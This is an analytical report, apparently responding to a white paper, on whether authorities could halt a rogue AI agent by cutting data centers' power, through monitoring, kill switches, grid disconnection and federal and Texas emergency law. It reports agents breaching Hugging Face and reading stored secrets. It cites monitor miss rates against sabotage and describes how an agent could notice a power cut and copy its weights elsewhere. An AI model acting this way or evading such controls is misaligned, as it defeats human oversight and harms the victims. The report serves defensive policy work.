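OpenAI's new measures focus on preventing another hours-long delay. The company now monitors its more capable models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, during tests and training in which they can use tools. According to its technical report, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after worrying activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, it expects the people on call to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

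Under that rule, the tests of July 19 would have stopped by about 13:00, more than an hour and a half before agents began reading the stored secrets. Staff also now need a reason to let a test continue, which they did not need in June. The rule still relies on their judgment, and the people who let the test continue in June understood quite well which agents were responsible. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert, and on others that would let responders halt every run of a given type across the company. It says its eventual aim is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues."

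OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since many agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But the estimate makes the monitors look a little too good, because OpenAI adjusted them in its retrospective reviews to recognize the kinds of behavior found in this incident, and the next incident may involve different behavior.

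Anthropic has focused more on testing whether one AI can catch another committing sabotage. Axios reported results from the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. A monitor faced each of 40 simulated attacks ten times. It missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. Anthropic's figure of 50 percent detection therefore seems to count an attack as caught if the monitor flagged it at least once in ten tries. A real attacker might try only once, and the chance of catching a single attempt at an attack picked at random from the 40 is between 23 and 47 percent. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which are now patched.

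MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. It lets an operator halt one request, one agent or a customer's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This is a commercial version of the second rung of the ladder. It suits an agent that uses passwords its owner issued, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face used passwords they had found exposed on the internet, which OpenAI could not have canceled with any switch.

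All three companies' measures depend on an operator who wants to stop the agent and can still reach it. A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, would remove that dependence by building AI chips that run only with a valid license. Whoever issued the licenses could withdraw one and cut off the agent's computing power, wherever its machines were and whether or not their owner agreed. The center concedes that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against determined attempts to get around them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to put the mechanism in all such chips, and those already installed without it would keep running.

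## Northern Virginia, July 2026: data centers that left the grid and kept running

On July 22, 2026, the day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, data centers in Northern Virginia cut their draw from the grid by roughly 3,800 megawatts in less than two minutes. A failed power line, rather than a rogue AI or an official order, had caused them to switch to their own batteries and generators, and their computers kept running.

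Colgan and colleagues expect backup power to make the last step on their ladder, disconnection from the grid, ineffective. The Virginia event is strong evidence that backup takes over when the grid supply falters, but much weaker evidence that it would keep a building's computers running if an official were determined to stop them.

### A loose connection and two waves of departures

*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), presented to PJM's operating committee two weeks later, set out the sequence of events alongside preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion Energy. One cable of a pair on a 230-kilovolt line had pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it. According to Dominion, the connection apparently overheated because its bolts were badly tightened. The line short-circuited at 07:56:09, and its breakers opened within two or three cycles of the alternating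 current, at most a twentieth of a second.

Utilities program breakers to reclose automatically after a fault because many faults, such as a branch brushing a wire, last only a moment. The breakers on this line reclosed almost at once, then again at one end at 07:56:25 and at the other at 07:56:30. Because the fault was permanent, each attempt recreated the short circuit and briefly lowered the voltage in the surrounding area.

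At 07:56:33 Dominion logged the loss of 2,970 MW of demand as data centers moved to their own power. This drop in demand raised the voltage on the network, and at 07:57:40 the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect. Over the next two minutes more capacitor banks, which raise voltage, disconnected from the network, and operators switched in reactors, which lower it.

Across PJM's territory, demand fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW in 65 seconds. This left power plants producing almost 4,000 MW more than PJM needed. Much of the surplus flowed into neighboring grids, and PJM's net outflow rose from 2,119 to 5,304 MW in half a minute. The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, reached 60.092. PJM turned generators down and was back within its permitted limits in nine minutes; the rules allow 30. The data centers returned to grid power within half an hour.

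Published totals for the event differ because they measure different things:

- About 3,800 MW is the fall in demand across PJM (3,779 MW before rounding).
- 3,869 MW is the fall in Dominion's zone alone, from 17,448 to 13,579 MW.
- 4,069 MW is the sum of the two waves.

The preliminary findings do not explain why these figures differ, but the differences are easy to account for. PJM's figure is a net change across 13 states and the District of Columbia, where other customers were starting a hot working day. If their demand was rising by 5,000 MW an hour, which is plausible for a July morning, the increase would have hidden about 90 MW of the drop. The sum of the waves is probably the highest figure because some data centers from the first wave were already back on the grid when the second wave left. The companies' clocks also differ slightly, since PJM recorded its lowest demand nearly a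 minute before Dominion's time for the second wave. These differences matter little for a power cut, because on any of the three figures, more than a fifth of the demand in Dominion's zone disappeared without warning to grid operators.

### The earlier events, and the two in the white paper

PJM counts two similar events in the same zone, of about 1,500 MW each, on July 10, 2024, and February 17, 2025. A failed lightning arrester caused the first, and a tree falling on a line caused the second. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Report on the Evaluation of Cybersecurity* (2025) gives higher figures from Dominion, 1,551 MW for 2024 and 1,800 MW for 2025. The 2025 event involved roughly 40 data centers, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in MishTalk's *A New Threat to the Grid*. The average was therefore about 40 MW per data center.

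The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, investigated the 2024 event. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes six short circuits in 82 seconds as the breakers kept trying to restore the line. Each time, voltage in the area dipped to between 25 and 40 percent of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds. All of the lost demand came from data centers.

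In their summary, Colgan and colleagues refer to "two recent events" in which backup power kept data centers running, but they don't name them. The July 2026 event is very likely one of them, because it was the largest PJM has experienced and happened three months before the white paper came out. The other is probably one of the two earlier Virginia events, both of which followed the same course as the one in July.

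In the summary, Colgan and colleagues describe the grid connection as "severed", but the utilities in Virginia did not cut off the data centers. NERC found that the customers' own protection systems, not utility equipment, disconnected all of the demand lost in 2024. In 2026 the faulty line was out of service, but the rest of the network still had power to deliver, and the data centers stopped drawing it. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, complained that they were "disconnecting too early".

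### How backup power takes over

A data center's computers cannot tolerate even a brief loss of power, so they draw electricity through an uninterruptible power supply, or UPS. In the most common design, electronics monitor the incoming voltage and switch to batteries when it sags. NERC describes central units of 2 to 5 MW, each feeding a section of the building, and units of 3 or 4 kW installed in individual server racks. The batteries hold only enough energy to cover a short disturbance or the time a diesel generator takes to start.

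Some sites use a rotary system instead. A heavy flywheel keeps a generator turning for the first few seconds, and a clutch connects a diesel engine before the flywheel slows down too much. These systems start their engines even for a momentary dip. Somebody usually has to switch the building back to the grid by hand, whereas battery systems normally reconnect automatically within moments.

Another setting explains why so many data centers disconnect from the grid together and stay off it. Many count voltage dips, and if they detect three within a minute, they switch to backup power until a person reconnects them. In a presentation, NERC (2025) called this "3 strikes you're out" and noted that automatic reclosing of a faulted line typically produces three faults in that time. In 2024, about 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third dip and did not return for hours. The July 2026 sequence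 looks much the same. According to Dominion's log, the short circuit occurred four times in the 24 seconds before the first wave disconnected.

The settings are cautious because the people who choose them have much more to lose from an outage than from an unneeded switch to battery. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who works on data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes that "a transfer to battery costs nothing and a dropped rack costs everything." From the data centers' point of view, the equipment worked as intended on July 22, and Savalia describes the day as thousands of small successes happening at once.

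Regulators now want data centers to stay connected through brief dips. Texas began requiring this in August 2026, and PJM expects NERC to write national requirements in 2027. These rules would make a repeat of July 22 less likely, but they would not help an official trying to stop a rogue AI, because they concern brief disturbances. A data center that stays connected through a 60-millisecond dip will still start its generators if the supply stays off.

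### How long could a site run?

How long a building can run without the grid depends mostly on its fuel supply. A gallon of diesel contains about 40 kilowatt-hours, and a large generator turns roughly 35 percent of that into electricity, or about 14 kilowatt-hours. A colocation data center that uses 30 MW, including cooling, and runs entirely on diesel generators would therefore burn about 2,140 gallons an hour (30,000 kW ÷ 14 kWh per gallon).

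Suppose its tanks hold 100,000 gallons. These are round engineering assumptions, and tank sizes vary a lot, but storage for a day or two is common.

| Load still running | Fuel burned per hour | Time on 100,000 gallons |
|---|---|---|
| 30 MW (whole building) | 2,140 gallons | 47 hours |
| 15 MW (half the building) | 1,070 gallons | 93 hours |
| 3 MW (one tenant) | 214 gallons | 19 days |

With half the fuel, each of these times would halve. AI agents work so quickly that even one day is a long time. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13, so a full tank would have kept a data center running for most of it.

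As the bottom row of the table shows, if officials cut the grid supply and the other tenants cooperated by moving their work elsewhere and shutting down their machines, the fuel would last much longer for the tenant that stayed. An uncooperative operator could deliberately get the same result by switching off everyone else. At such a low load, the operator would run only one or two generators and keep the rest as spares.

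These data centers are vulnerable because they need to refuel. At full load the example site burns about 51,000 gallons a day, or seven 7,500-gallon tanker trucks. Police with the authority to turn the trucks away could easily do so, since trucks are slow and need a driver and a gate. A blockade would shut down the whole building in about two days, but if the fuel were powering only a single tenant's 3 MW of machines, officials might have to keep it up for nearly three weeks. By then they could surely have got a court order and gone inside.

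There is little public evidence of how long data centers can run without the grid. The best from the Virginia events is from 2024, when 1,260 MW of data center load stayed off the grid for hours, far longer than the batteries could have lasted. *Virginia Data Center Ran Diesel Generators for 24 Hours*, in Edison, describes a longer run, probably at the off-grid data center whose gas turbines failed in July 2026. That run shows that a site can last a day on diesel generators, although nobody was trying to cut off its fuel.

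Long generator runs may also become more common. During a heatwave in early July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centers to use their backup generators and free up power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Wellinghoff, Baclig and Kaun (2026) warn in *The AI boom could shift diesel generators from backup to everyday use* that such use could bring residents more pollution and noise. They write for Inlyte Energy, a battery company with an interest in replacing diesel, but the concern is reasonable. Regular use could also make it harder to stop a rogue AI by cutting power, because generators that run often are more likely to work when a site loses grid power, and sites that expect frequent use have reason to store more fuel.

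### Would a deliberate cut go the same way?

A data center would almost certainly keep running for the first few minutes after authorities cut its power. Its uninterruptible power supply responds to a loss of voltage regardless of the cause. The batteries take the load and the generators start whether a cable has slipped out of its sleeve or a utility worker has opened a breaker on a governor's orders. Three events over three summers and winters, involving dozens of buildings, make this about as well established as anything in the white paper.

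The Virginia data centers, however, left a grid that was still working, and their operators could go back whenever they liked. They did not have to find out how long the fuel would last, how well the generators would run on the second day, or whether suppliers would deliver to a building that the authorities were trying to shut down. Nobody was trying to stop the computers on July 22, so the event does not show how well a site would hold out against deliberate efforts to stop it.

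Unlike an accident, a deliberate cut also gives the agent a warning. Many data centers report the state of their power supply to their tenants, and an agent with access to those reports would learn that something was wrong while it still had many hours of electricity left. In that time, it could copy its weights to rented machines elsewhere. Cutting the power first and shutting down the generators later could therefore be worse than waiting until officials were ready to do both. They would also need to cut the network connection at the same moment, since the routers run on backup power too.

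Many data centers have an emergency power-off switch, installed to protect staff and firefighters, that immediately disconnects the computers from all power, including backup. The switch works without the utility's help, but someone has to be inside to press it. If people can't get into the building, they can't reach the generators either.

### What a sudden disconnection does to everyone else

Grid operators must keep generation and demand almost exactly equal at every moment. When a large customer disconnects, power plants briefly keep putting in the same energy, and the surplus speeds up their generators, which raises the frequency. Voltage rises too, because lines carrying less current lose less voltage, while capacitors sized for heavy demand keep raising it. If frequency or voltage goes too high, equipment can suffer damage or disconnect to protect itself, which may set off further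 disturbances. This happened on a small scale on July 22, when the first group of data centers to disconnect pushed up the voltage and caused a second group to disconnect.

NERC points out that engineers have historically planned the grid to survive the sudden loss of big power plants and have given less thought to the loss of big customers. Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads* that losing a single very large facility can disturb the system as much as losing a large generating unit. They also warn that a site that reconnects quickly and without coordination can cause a new imbalance. Henry writes in *Large Load Risk* that the July frequency spike was visible across the Eastern Interconnection, the network that links most of eastern North America, and that conditions took longer than usual to return to normal.

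None of this is a serious objection to disconnecting the building in the white paper's example. If losing 3,800 MW of demand raised the frequency by about 0.09 hertz, losing the building's 30 MW would raise it by less than a thousandth of a hertz, which no one would notice. The local voltage might need a small correction. The disconnection would harm the other tenants and their customers, and noise from the generators would disturb the neighbors.

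The rogue agent would need far less than 30 MW. A rack of recent AI servers draws about 130 kilowatts, so if one copy of a model fits in a single rack, it accounts for less than half a percent of the building's demand. Some sites are much larger, though. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) notes that single customers now exceed a gigawatt, more than 30 times the size of the example site. Disconnecting one of those without warning could significantly disturb the grid, and much of the trouble on July 22 came from the lack of warning. But officials planning a shutdown can warn the grid operator, which can turn power plants down as the site's demand falls.

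The danger grows if officials know roughly where an agent is but not which building it is in. Dominion puts the maximum demand of the data center cluster in Loudoun County at about 4,250 MW, equal to some 140 buildings of 30 MW. Shutting off power to the whole cluster to be sure of cutting off one tenant would repeat the July event on a slightly larger scale and disturb the grid for half a continent. The agent would still be running, because nearly every building would switch to generators.

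A rogue AI might also hold the grid hostage. According to the Virginia State Corporation Commission, the FBI told a Virginia working group in 2025 that an adversary could use compromised data centers or cryptocurrency mines to destabilize the grid. The FBI was referring to hostile states. An AI that controlled the power equipment of a gigawatt site could make the same threat by switching the site's demand off and on, though an AI with only a few racks in a shared building could not.

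### Data centers with no grid connection to cut

Some of the largest planned AI sites will not use the grid at all. Pomerantz (2026), in *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*, cites a report that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt, gas-powered, off-grid data center in West Texas. Microsoft and Chevron are developing another of about 2 gigawatts, 30 miles away. Developers go off-grid mainly because a large data center can wait five to seven years for a grid connection. Pomerantz cautions that many off-grid gas projects are speculative and will never be built.

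With no utility to call, officials would have to turn to the pipeline company. Most gas-fired plants keep little or no fuel on site, so closing a pipeline valve could stop the turbines fairly quickly. A gas-powered site without backup would therefore be easier to stop from outside than a grid-connected building with two days of diesel. Diesel backup, like that at the off-grid site in Virginia, would remove this advantage. Colgan and colleagues do not list pipeline companies among the actors on their ladder, but an emergency plan for West Texas would need to include them.

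Officials could easily find sites this large, but if they could not cut off the gas supply, they would have to deal with the operator directly.

### The case for electricity as a safety lever

People who worry about AI could reasonably pay more attention to electricity, despite what happened in Virginia. An agent can copy its weights to another computer, but nobody can move a site that uses hundreds of megawatts. Such a site needs land, transformers, a substation, a connection agreement, permits and often years of waiting. At several of these stages, a regulator or utility could ask what the building will run, who will rent space in it and how someone would shut it down, so that the answers are on file before any emergency.

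Physical controls also tend to fail for different reasons than software does. An agent that has falsified its owner's logs still needs electricity, and if people tried to cut it off, the agent would have to deal with guards, fuel deliveries and machines that can be switched off by hand. Even if it could do this, the preparation would take time and might expose it. On this view, the ability to cut power is worth having as one safeguard among several, even if it is unreliable.

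Governments already attach conditions to electricity for computing. Hydro-Québec, the public utility in Quebec, can require cryptocurrency miners to cut their demand to 5 percent of its recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. A similar contract for AI data centers could require operators to record which tenants can tolerate an interruption. Authorities could then tell whether a hospital's records are stored in the same building as the agent, one of the hardest questions in the extortion example.

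After a federal order of July 16, 2026, NERC is drafting rules that would require large computing sites to register and supply technical data, which could provide the basis for a national list of sites. NERC has also asked grid planners to collect data centers' UPS settings and information on how they reconnect. Neither effort has anything to do with rogue AI, but anyone planning a shutdown would want the same information.

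Such a list would help only if it included the right buildings. According to Wharton, the draft covers sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. Savalia gives a lower threshold in Power Magazine, 20 MW at 60 kilovolts. The 30 MW example site would be listed only under the lower threshold. Under either version, the register would name the building's owner and operator but not the tenants, who have the machines that matter.

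A more serious objection is that energy policy is moving toward data centers that can run without the grid, because grid operators are short of power. The Energy Department's heatwave instruction relied on backup generators, and so does PJM's proposal for supply emergencies. Ireland now requires new data centers to provide their own generating capacity. These measures help other customers but make it harder to stop a data center by cutting its grid supply. Permits are also a weaker check than they seem. Pomerantz describes how xAI ran gas turbines at Colossus without permits until it could get a grid connection.

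Electricity therefore gives authorities leverage mainly over big sites that are still waiting for a grid connection. These include most new training campuses and the largest buildings used for serving models. Their developers may accept conditions in exchange for a faster connection. To protect the climate and household bills, Pomerantz proposes connecting data centers sooner if they operate and pay in ways that benefit other customers. The same agreement could include a shutdown requirement.

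The argument is weakest for the building that Colgan and colleagues describe, a 30 MW colocation data center. It got its grid connection years ago, may fall below the registration threshold, and rents to tenants whose work the owner cannot see, so more control over the grid would not change much there. A separate switch for each tenant, tested yearly and wired to cut backup power too, would do more to stop an agent. The owner could install it without asking the utility.

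## Federal and Texas emergency powers over electricity

If a data center's owner refuses to switch off a rogue AI, officials need legal authority to order someone else to cut the power. The Energy Secretary can act quickly under two federal emergency powers over electricity, neither of which requires notice or a hearing. But Congress wrote them for other purposes: section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to keep electricity flowing during shortages, and section 215A to protect the grid from attack. Texas requires a means of disconnecting large new customers, but only for use when the state runs short of power.

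| Law | Trigger | Who gives the order | What they can order | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 202(c) | War, or an emergency such as a power shortage | Energy Secretary | Connections, generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity | 90 days, renewable, if the order may conflict with environmental law; otherwise no fixed limit |
| Section 215A | An attack on the grid or a solar storm, identified in writing by the President | Energy Secretary | Emergency measures to protect or restore the grid's reliability | 15 days, renewable if the President signs again |
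| Texas Senate Bill 6 | A shortage severe enough for rolling blackouts | Grid operator, through the local utility | Cuts to large customers connected after 2025 | As long as the shortage lasts |

### Who regulates a data center's electricity

The Federal Power Act divides the regulation of electricity between the federal government and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale sales between power companies and transmission between states. States oversee retail sales, in which the buyer is the customer who uses the electricity. A data center that buys from its local utility is a retail customer. The law firm Blank Rome (2025) notes that FERC can regulate only what Congress has authorized it to, and that the states have authority over everything else. FERC therefore has no general power to tell a utility to cut off a particular building.

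In a December 2025 order on data centers that share a site with a power plant, FERC again affirmed that states have "exclusive authority" over the specific terms of retail sales, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

Federal law also lets states act on their own. Under section 215, which covers reliability standards, a state may act to ensure the safety, adequacy and reliability of electric service within its borders, provided the action is consistent with the federal standards. FERC can suspend a state measure while it decides whether the two conflict. Disconnecting one 30 MW building would be unlikely to raise that question, but disconnecting all of Loudoun County's data centers might.

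### FERC's October 2026 decision on PJM

FERC recently applied this division to a plan much milder than an emergency shutdown. PJM had proposed moving data centers onto backup power when supply runs low. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) explains that the plan would have applied to new customers of 50 MW or more that had not brought enough new electricity supply with them. These customers would have had to cut their demand before any households were shut off.

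PJM planned to tell utilities how much demand to cut in each area and leave them and the states to identify the customers, rather than choose the buildings itself. According to an executive summary by PJM (2026), the transmission owner or local distributor would coordinate the cuts, working with the state.

On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that the commission found the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory. The commission objected that some provisions would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed", as quoted in Gayed's investment newsletter *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (2026). The decision left the issue largely to the states, according to SEJ's news summary *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power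 To Data Centers* (2026).

This weakens the case for relying on a grid operator to handle a rogue AI. Managing shortages is a large part of PJM's job. If it may not write rules about which retail customers lose power in a shortage, it would have an even harder time defending a rule about what those customers' computers are doing. Jurisdiction is the main obstacle. A charge of discrimination would matter less, because a utility can defend treating one customer differently by giving a good reason, and a rogue AI would be a very good one.

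The decision leaves PJM's ordinary emergency procedures in place. The last of these is the "manual load dump", in which PJM orders utilities to cut off customers to save the grid. PJM could tell Dominion to drop 30 MW, but it would need a grid problem to justify the order, and Dominion would normally spread the cuts according to its own plan.

FERC accepted the 50 MW definition of a large load and a registry of such customers, effective October 12. PJM says the registry covers existing and new sites and records their location, size, backup generation and fuel type. States, utilities and regulators can see the information, subject to confidentiality rules. Like NERC's planned register, it seems to omit tenants' names, and the 30 MW building in the extortion example is too small to be included.

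PJM may file a revised plan. Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) points out that this was the second setback in ten days for PJM, whose emergency auction for new power supply FERC had just suspended.

The boundary between federal and state authority could still move. In October 2025 the Energy Department asserted that FERC has jurisdiction over how large loads connect to the grid, according to the law firm White & Case. If that view prevails, FERC could attach conditions to new connections, and could in principle require a breaker that can be opened remotely. FERC has also ordered regional grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. Their responses cover faster reviews of connection requests, flexible demand, new supply and cost transparency, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.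 These measures have little to do with stopping a rogue AI.

### Section 202(c): keeping the power on

The Energy Department regularly uses section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, mostly to keep power plants running. Under the U.S. Code, the section applies in wartime and in emergencies caused by a sudden increase in demand, by a shortage of electricity, generating or transmission facilities, or fuel or water for power plants, or by "other causes". The text still refers to "the Commission", but the Energy Secretary now holds the power, according to the department's *DOE's Use of Federal Power Act Emergency Authority*.

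The Secretary may order temporary connections between facilities and whatever generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity would best meet the emergency and serve the public interest. The order can take effect at once. If the companies involved cannot agree on terms, including who compensates whom, officials can settle them afterward.

The 90-day limit applies only to orders that may conflict with environmental law, and the Secretary can renew those. Congress set no fixed limit on other orders, though it described the connections as temporary. Officials dealing with a rogue AI would need an order only until someone entered the building and switched off the machines, so either kind of order could last long enough.

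The Department of Energy under Secretary Chris Wright has interpreted "emergency" broadly. In May 2025 it ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before its planned closure, and then kept renewing the order. Michigan's attorney general challenged the order in court. A department willing to treat a planned plant closure as an emergency would probably treat an AI that was breaking into hospitals as one too.

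The department has also used its emergency authority on data centers. In January 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, it authorized ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, to call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites. Within days, the department gave grid operators in the East similar authority. It turned to data centers' generators again during the July heatwave.

These orders are the closest precedents for a federal order that takes a data center off the grid. But in each case officials wanted the site to generate its own electricity, and its computers could keep running. That fits the statute easily, because running a generator is "generation". An official trying to stop a rogue AI would have to order the generators to stay off, and these orders set no precedent for that.

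It is also not entirely clear who must obey. The department's rules, published in the eCFR (the online federal regulations), cover any entity that owns or operates facilities for generating, transmitting or distributing electric power. A utility plainly qualifies. A data center with diesel generators also owns generating equipment, so the Secretary might be able to send the order directly to its operator. But the rules describe the corporations they cover as utilities, and a data center's lawyers would certainly raise this point.

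### Can a power to require delivery be a power to stop it?

The best argument for a broad reading is that directing electricity to some customers can mean denying it to others. If a storm left a substation with enough power for a hospital or a data center, but not both, an order to supply the hospital would leave the data center with none, and few people would question it. The Secretary's lawyers could argue that a rogue AI is an emergency arising from "other causes", and that delivering power to every customer except the data center running the AI would best meet it.

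That argument stretches the statute twice, by counting as an emergency something that has nothing to do with the supply of electricity, and by allowing an order whose whole purpose is to prevent a delivery. Either stretch might be acceptable alone. Wartime would remove only the first problem, since the Secretary would no longer have to show a shortage but would still be limited to the same kinds of orders.

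Judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. In the list of causes of an "emergency", the earlier items all concern supply and demand, so "other causes" most naturally means things like storms and broken equipment. The department's own regulations define an emergency as an unexpected inadequate supply of electricity. A rogue AI in a building with a working connection does not cause such a shortage, so the department would have to explain why it was ignoring its own definition if it called this an emergency.

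A bigger difficulty is that section 202(c) permits orders to connect, generate, deliver, interchange or transmit, all of which put electricity to use. It contains no language about cutting anyone off. Congress did write about ending connections in the next subsection, 202(d), which allows some companies to make temporary connections in an emergency and requires them to discontinue those connections when the emergency is over. An order to cut power would also fit poorly with the broader purpose stated at the start of section 202, "an abundant supply of electric energy throughout the United States".

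Recent Supreme Court decisions would not help the Secretary either. Since 2022 the court has been skeptical of agencies that claim major new powers under old statutes, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The provision dates from 1935, and a power to disconnect any customer whose computers the Secretary considers dangerous would be a major new use of it.

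A court would therefore probably reject a pure shutdown order under section 202(c), but only after the order had been issued. The Secretary could sign it in an afternoon, and a utility might well obey before anyone had filed a lawsuit. This is why the phrase "within the law" is so important to Colgan and colleagues' claim. The first person to assess the order would be a utility's lawyer, who would have perhaps an hour to decide whether the company was safer obeying or refusing.

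The Secretary would have a stronger case if the agent had already damaged the grid. If it had disabled a power plant's controls, for example, there would be an actual shortage of generating facilities, and cutting off the data center might protect the remaining deliveries. But the Secretary would still be using a power over electricity to stop a program, and by then section 215A would be the more natural choice.

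### Section 215A and an agent inside utilities' systems

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in December 2015, largely out of concern about attacks on the grid. The section defines a grid security emergency to include a physical attack that seriously harms the reliability of important grid infrastructure. The definition also covers a "malicious act using electronic communication", an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm, if it disrupts the devices or networks that keep that infrastructure reliable and significantly harms its reliability. Imminent danger of any of these events also qualifies.

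The President must first identify the emergency in writing. The Energy Secretary can then order whatever emergency measures the Secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the reliability of the infrastructure. The Secretary should consult the industry and other agencies as far as the urgency allows. The President must promptly notify Congress but does not need its approval.

In theory, this could all happen within hours, but nobody knows whether it would in practice, because no president used the power in the ten years after Congress created it. Congress gave the Department of Energy 180 days, until June 2016, to write procedures that would let it act fast. The department published them in January 2018, about 19 months late (Department of Energy, 2018).

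Section 215A might apply to the extorting agent because its victims include utilities. Whether it does depends on which of their computers the agent has reached.

Suppose the AI has reached only a utility's billing and payments systems, which is all it needs for its false consulting fees. The utility can still deliver electricity, and the AI has no obvious reason to interfere with the supply, because its victims must stay in business to keep paying. The President could hardly say that the grid's reliability was in imminent danger, so the Secretary could not act.

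Suppose the AI has also reached the control systems that operators use to open breakers and adjust power plants. Even if it hasn't touched anything, an unknown program that controls that equipment, is run by nobody and is already committing extortion looks a lot like an imminent danger. A president would have a respectable case for acting, so the statement that federal officials could not swiftly and lawfully cut the power seems too strong for this version of the scenario.

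The word "malicious" could still cause trouble, because it normally describes a person's intentions, and in a loss of control no person intends the harm. The government would argue that extortion is malicious whoever commits it, or that the word describes the kind of act rather than the state of mind behind it. A judge might well accept this in the middle of a crisis, but Congress could easily remove the doubt by adding a few words on autonomous systems.

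Section 215A protects the grid, so it applies to a rogue AI only if the AI threatens the grid. The hospitals in the example therefore do not count. An agent that shut down every hospital in Virginia and left the utilities alone would not create a grid security emergency, however many people died. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would not have created one either.

If the section does apply, its great advantage over section 202(c) is that the Secretary can send orders to any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure. The term "emergency measures" could also cover almost anything that protects reliability. Because a data center uses electricity, the Secretary could try ordering its operator to switch off the tenant's machines, in which case backup power would not matter.

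The operator could dispute that. Critical electric infrastructure means parts of the bulk-power system, the network of large power plants and high-voltage lines, and federal law excludes local distribution from that system. A gigawatt campus with its own high-voltage substation clearly uses the bulk-power system, but a 30 MW building on a local line uses it only in the sense that every household does. If that were enough, the Secretary could give emergency orders to every household in the country, and a court might hesitate to accept that. An order to the utility would be legally safer but much less effective.

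An order expires after 15 days, and the Secretary can reissue it only if the President signs a new determination. Fifteen days is ample time to send someone into a building, but a single tenant's diesel could last longer.

### The switch that Texas requires

Texas Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, is probably the nearest thing in American law to an electrical kill switch for data centers. If a customer of 75 MW or more connects to the ERCOT grid after December 31, 2025, the local utility must have a way to cut that customer's demand during "firm load shed", the industry's term for rolling blackouts. Any equipment this requires must be installed before the customer connects. Some critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities are exempt.

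ERCOT decides when a power shortage requires blackouts and tells each utility how much demand to drop. The utility then operates the equipment. Earlier in an emergency, ERCOT can have the utility require large customers to reduce their demand or switch to backup generators, which customers must disclose when they apply to connect. The Public Utility Commission of Texas writes the detailed rules in several proceedings and can lower the 75 MW threshold if it sees a need.

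Texas could impose this requirement because it is a state. FERC objected to PJM deciding which retail customers would lose power, but the Texas legislature may decide that for customers in Texas. The requirement also counters the complaint that a mandatory switch would drive the industry away, since Texas badly wants data centers and passed the law anyway. Breakers are cheap compared with a data center, particularly if the builders know about them from the start.

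A utility could physically use the Texas switch at any time, but the statute provides for its use in a power shortage. An AI that is robbing hospitals does not cause a shortage, so it would not meet that condition. Lawmakers could add another condition in one sentence, but they would have to decide who could invoke it and on what evidence, which is much harder than measuring whether a grid has enough power.

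The switch would also not cover the building in the extortion example, which is too small and too old to qualify. At a site that did qualify, the generators would keep running. A switch that also cut off the generators would have to be on the customer's side of the meter, where utilities do not normally own equipment.

### What a utility can do without an order

Without an order, a utility has to rely on its terms of service to disconnect a customer. Virginia law requires utilities to provide reasonably adequate service to customers along their lines, and the State Corporation Commission approves the terms on which they may stop. Such terms usually let a utility disconnect a customer at once if the wiring is dangerous, someone has tampered with the meter, or the customer's equipment disturbs the supply to others. Dominion's terms follow this pattern. A utility normally has to give notice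 before disconnecting a customer for an unpaid bill.

A rogue AI gives the utility none of these reasons, because the wiring is sound, the meter works and the data center pays its bills. If the agent had broken into Dominion's own computers, Dominion could try to argue that the customer's equipment was interfering with its system. That argument has some merit, since the interference would be real. But the people who draft such clauses are thinking of large motors that make the neighbors' lights flicker, and Dominion would have to rely on investigators to identify which building the attack came from.

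If Dominion guessed wrong, the data center's owner could complain to the commission and sue for breach of contract. Utilities' terms often limit their liability for interruptions, but those limits are least likely to protect a utility that cut off a customer on purpose. The tenants would probably claim against the owner, who would try to pass the claims on to Dominion.

The bill would be small while generators kept the computers running. At $4 a gallon, diesel for the 30 MW building would cost roughly $200,000 a day, less what the owner saved on electricity. The tenants would lose nothing until the generators stopped and the computers shut down. A utility's executives would therefore face the greatest liability when disconnection was most useful.

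Even a federal order would only partly protect the utility. A company that breaks environmental law by obeying an order under section 202(c) cannot be penalized under that law. Section 215A adds protection from penalties under the Federal Power Act's own rules, unless the company acts with gross negligence. Neither section expressly protects a utility from a customer's claim for breach of contract. The utility could argue that it had to obey the government, and it would probably win if the order was valid. If a court later set aside a section 202(c) order, the environmental protection would survive, but Congress provided no similar protection against contract claims.

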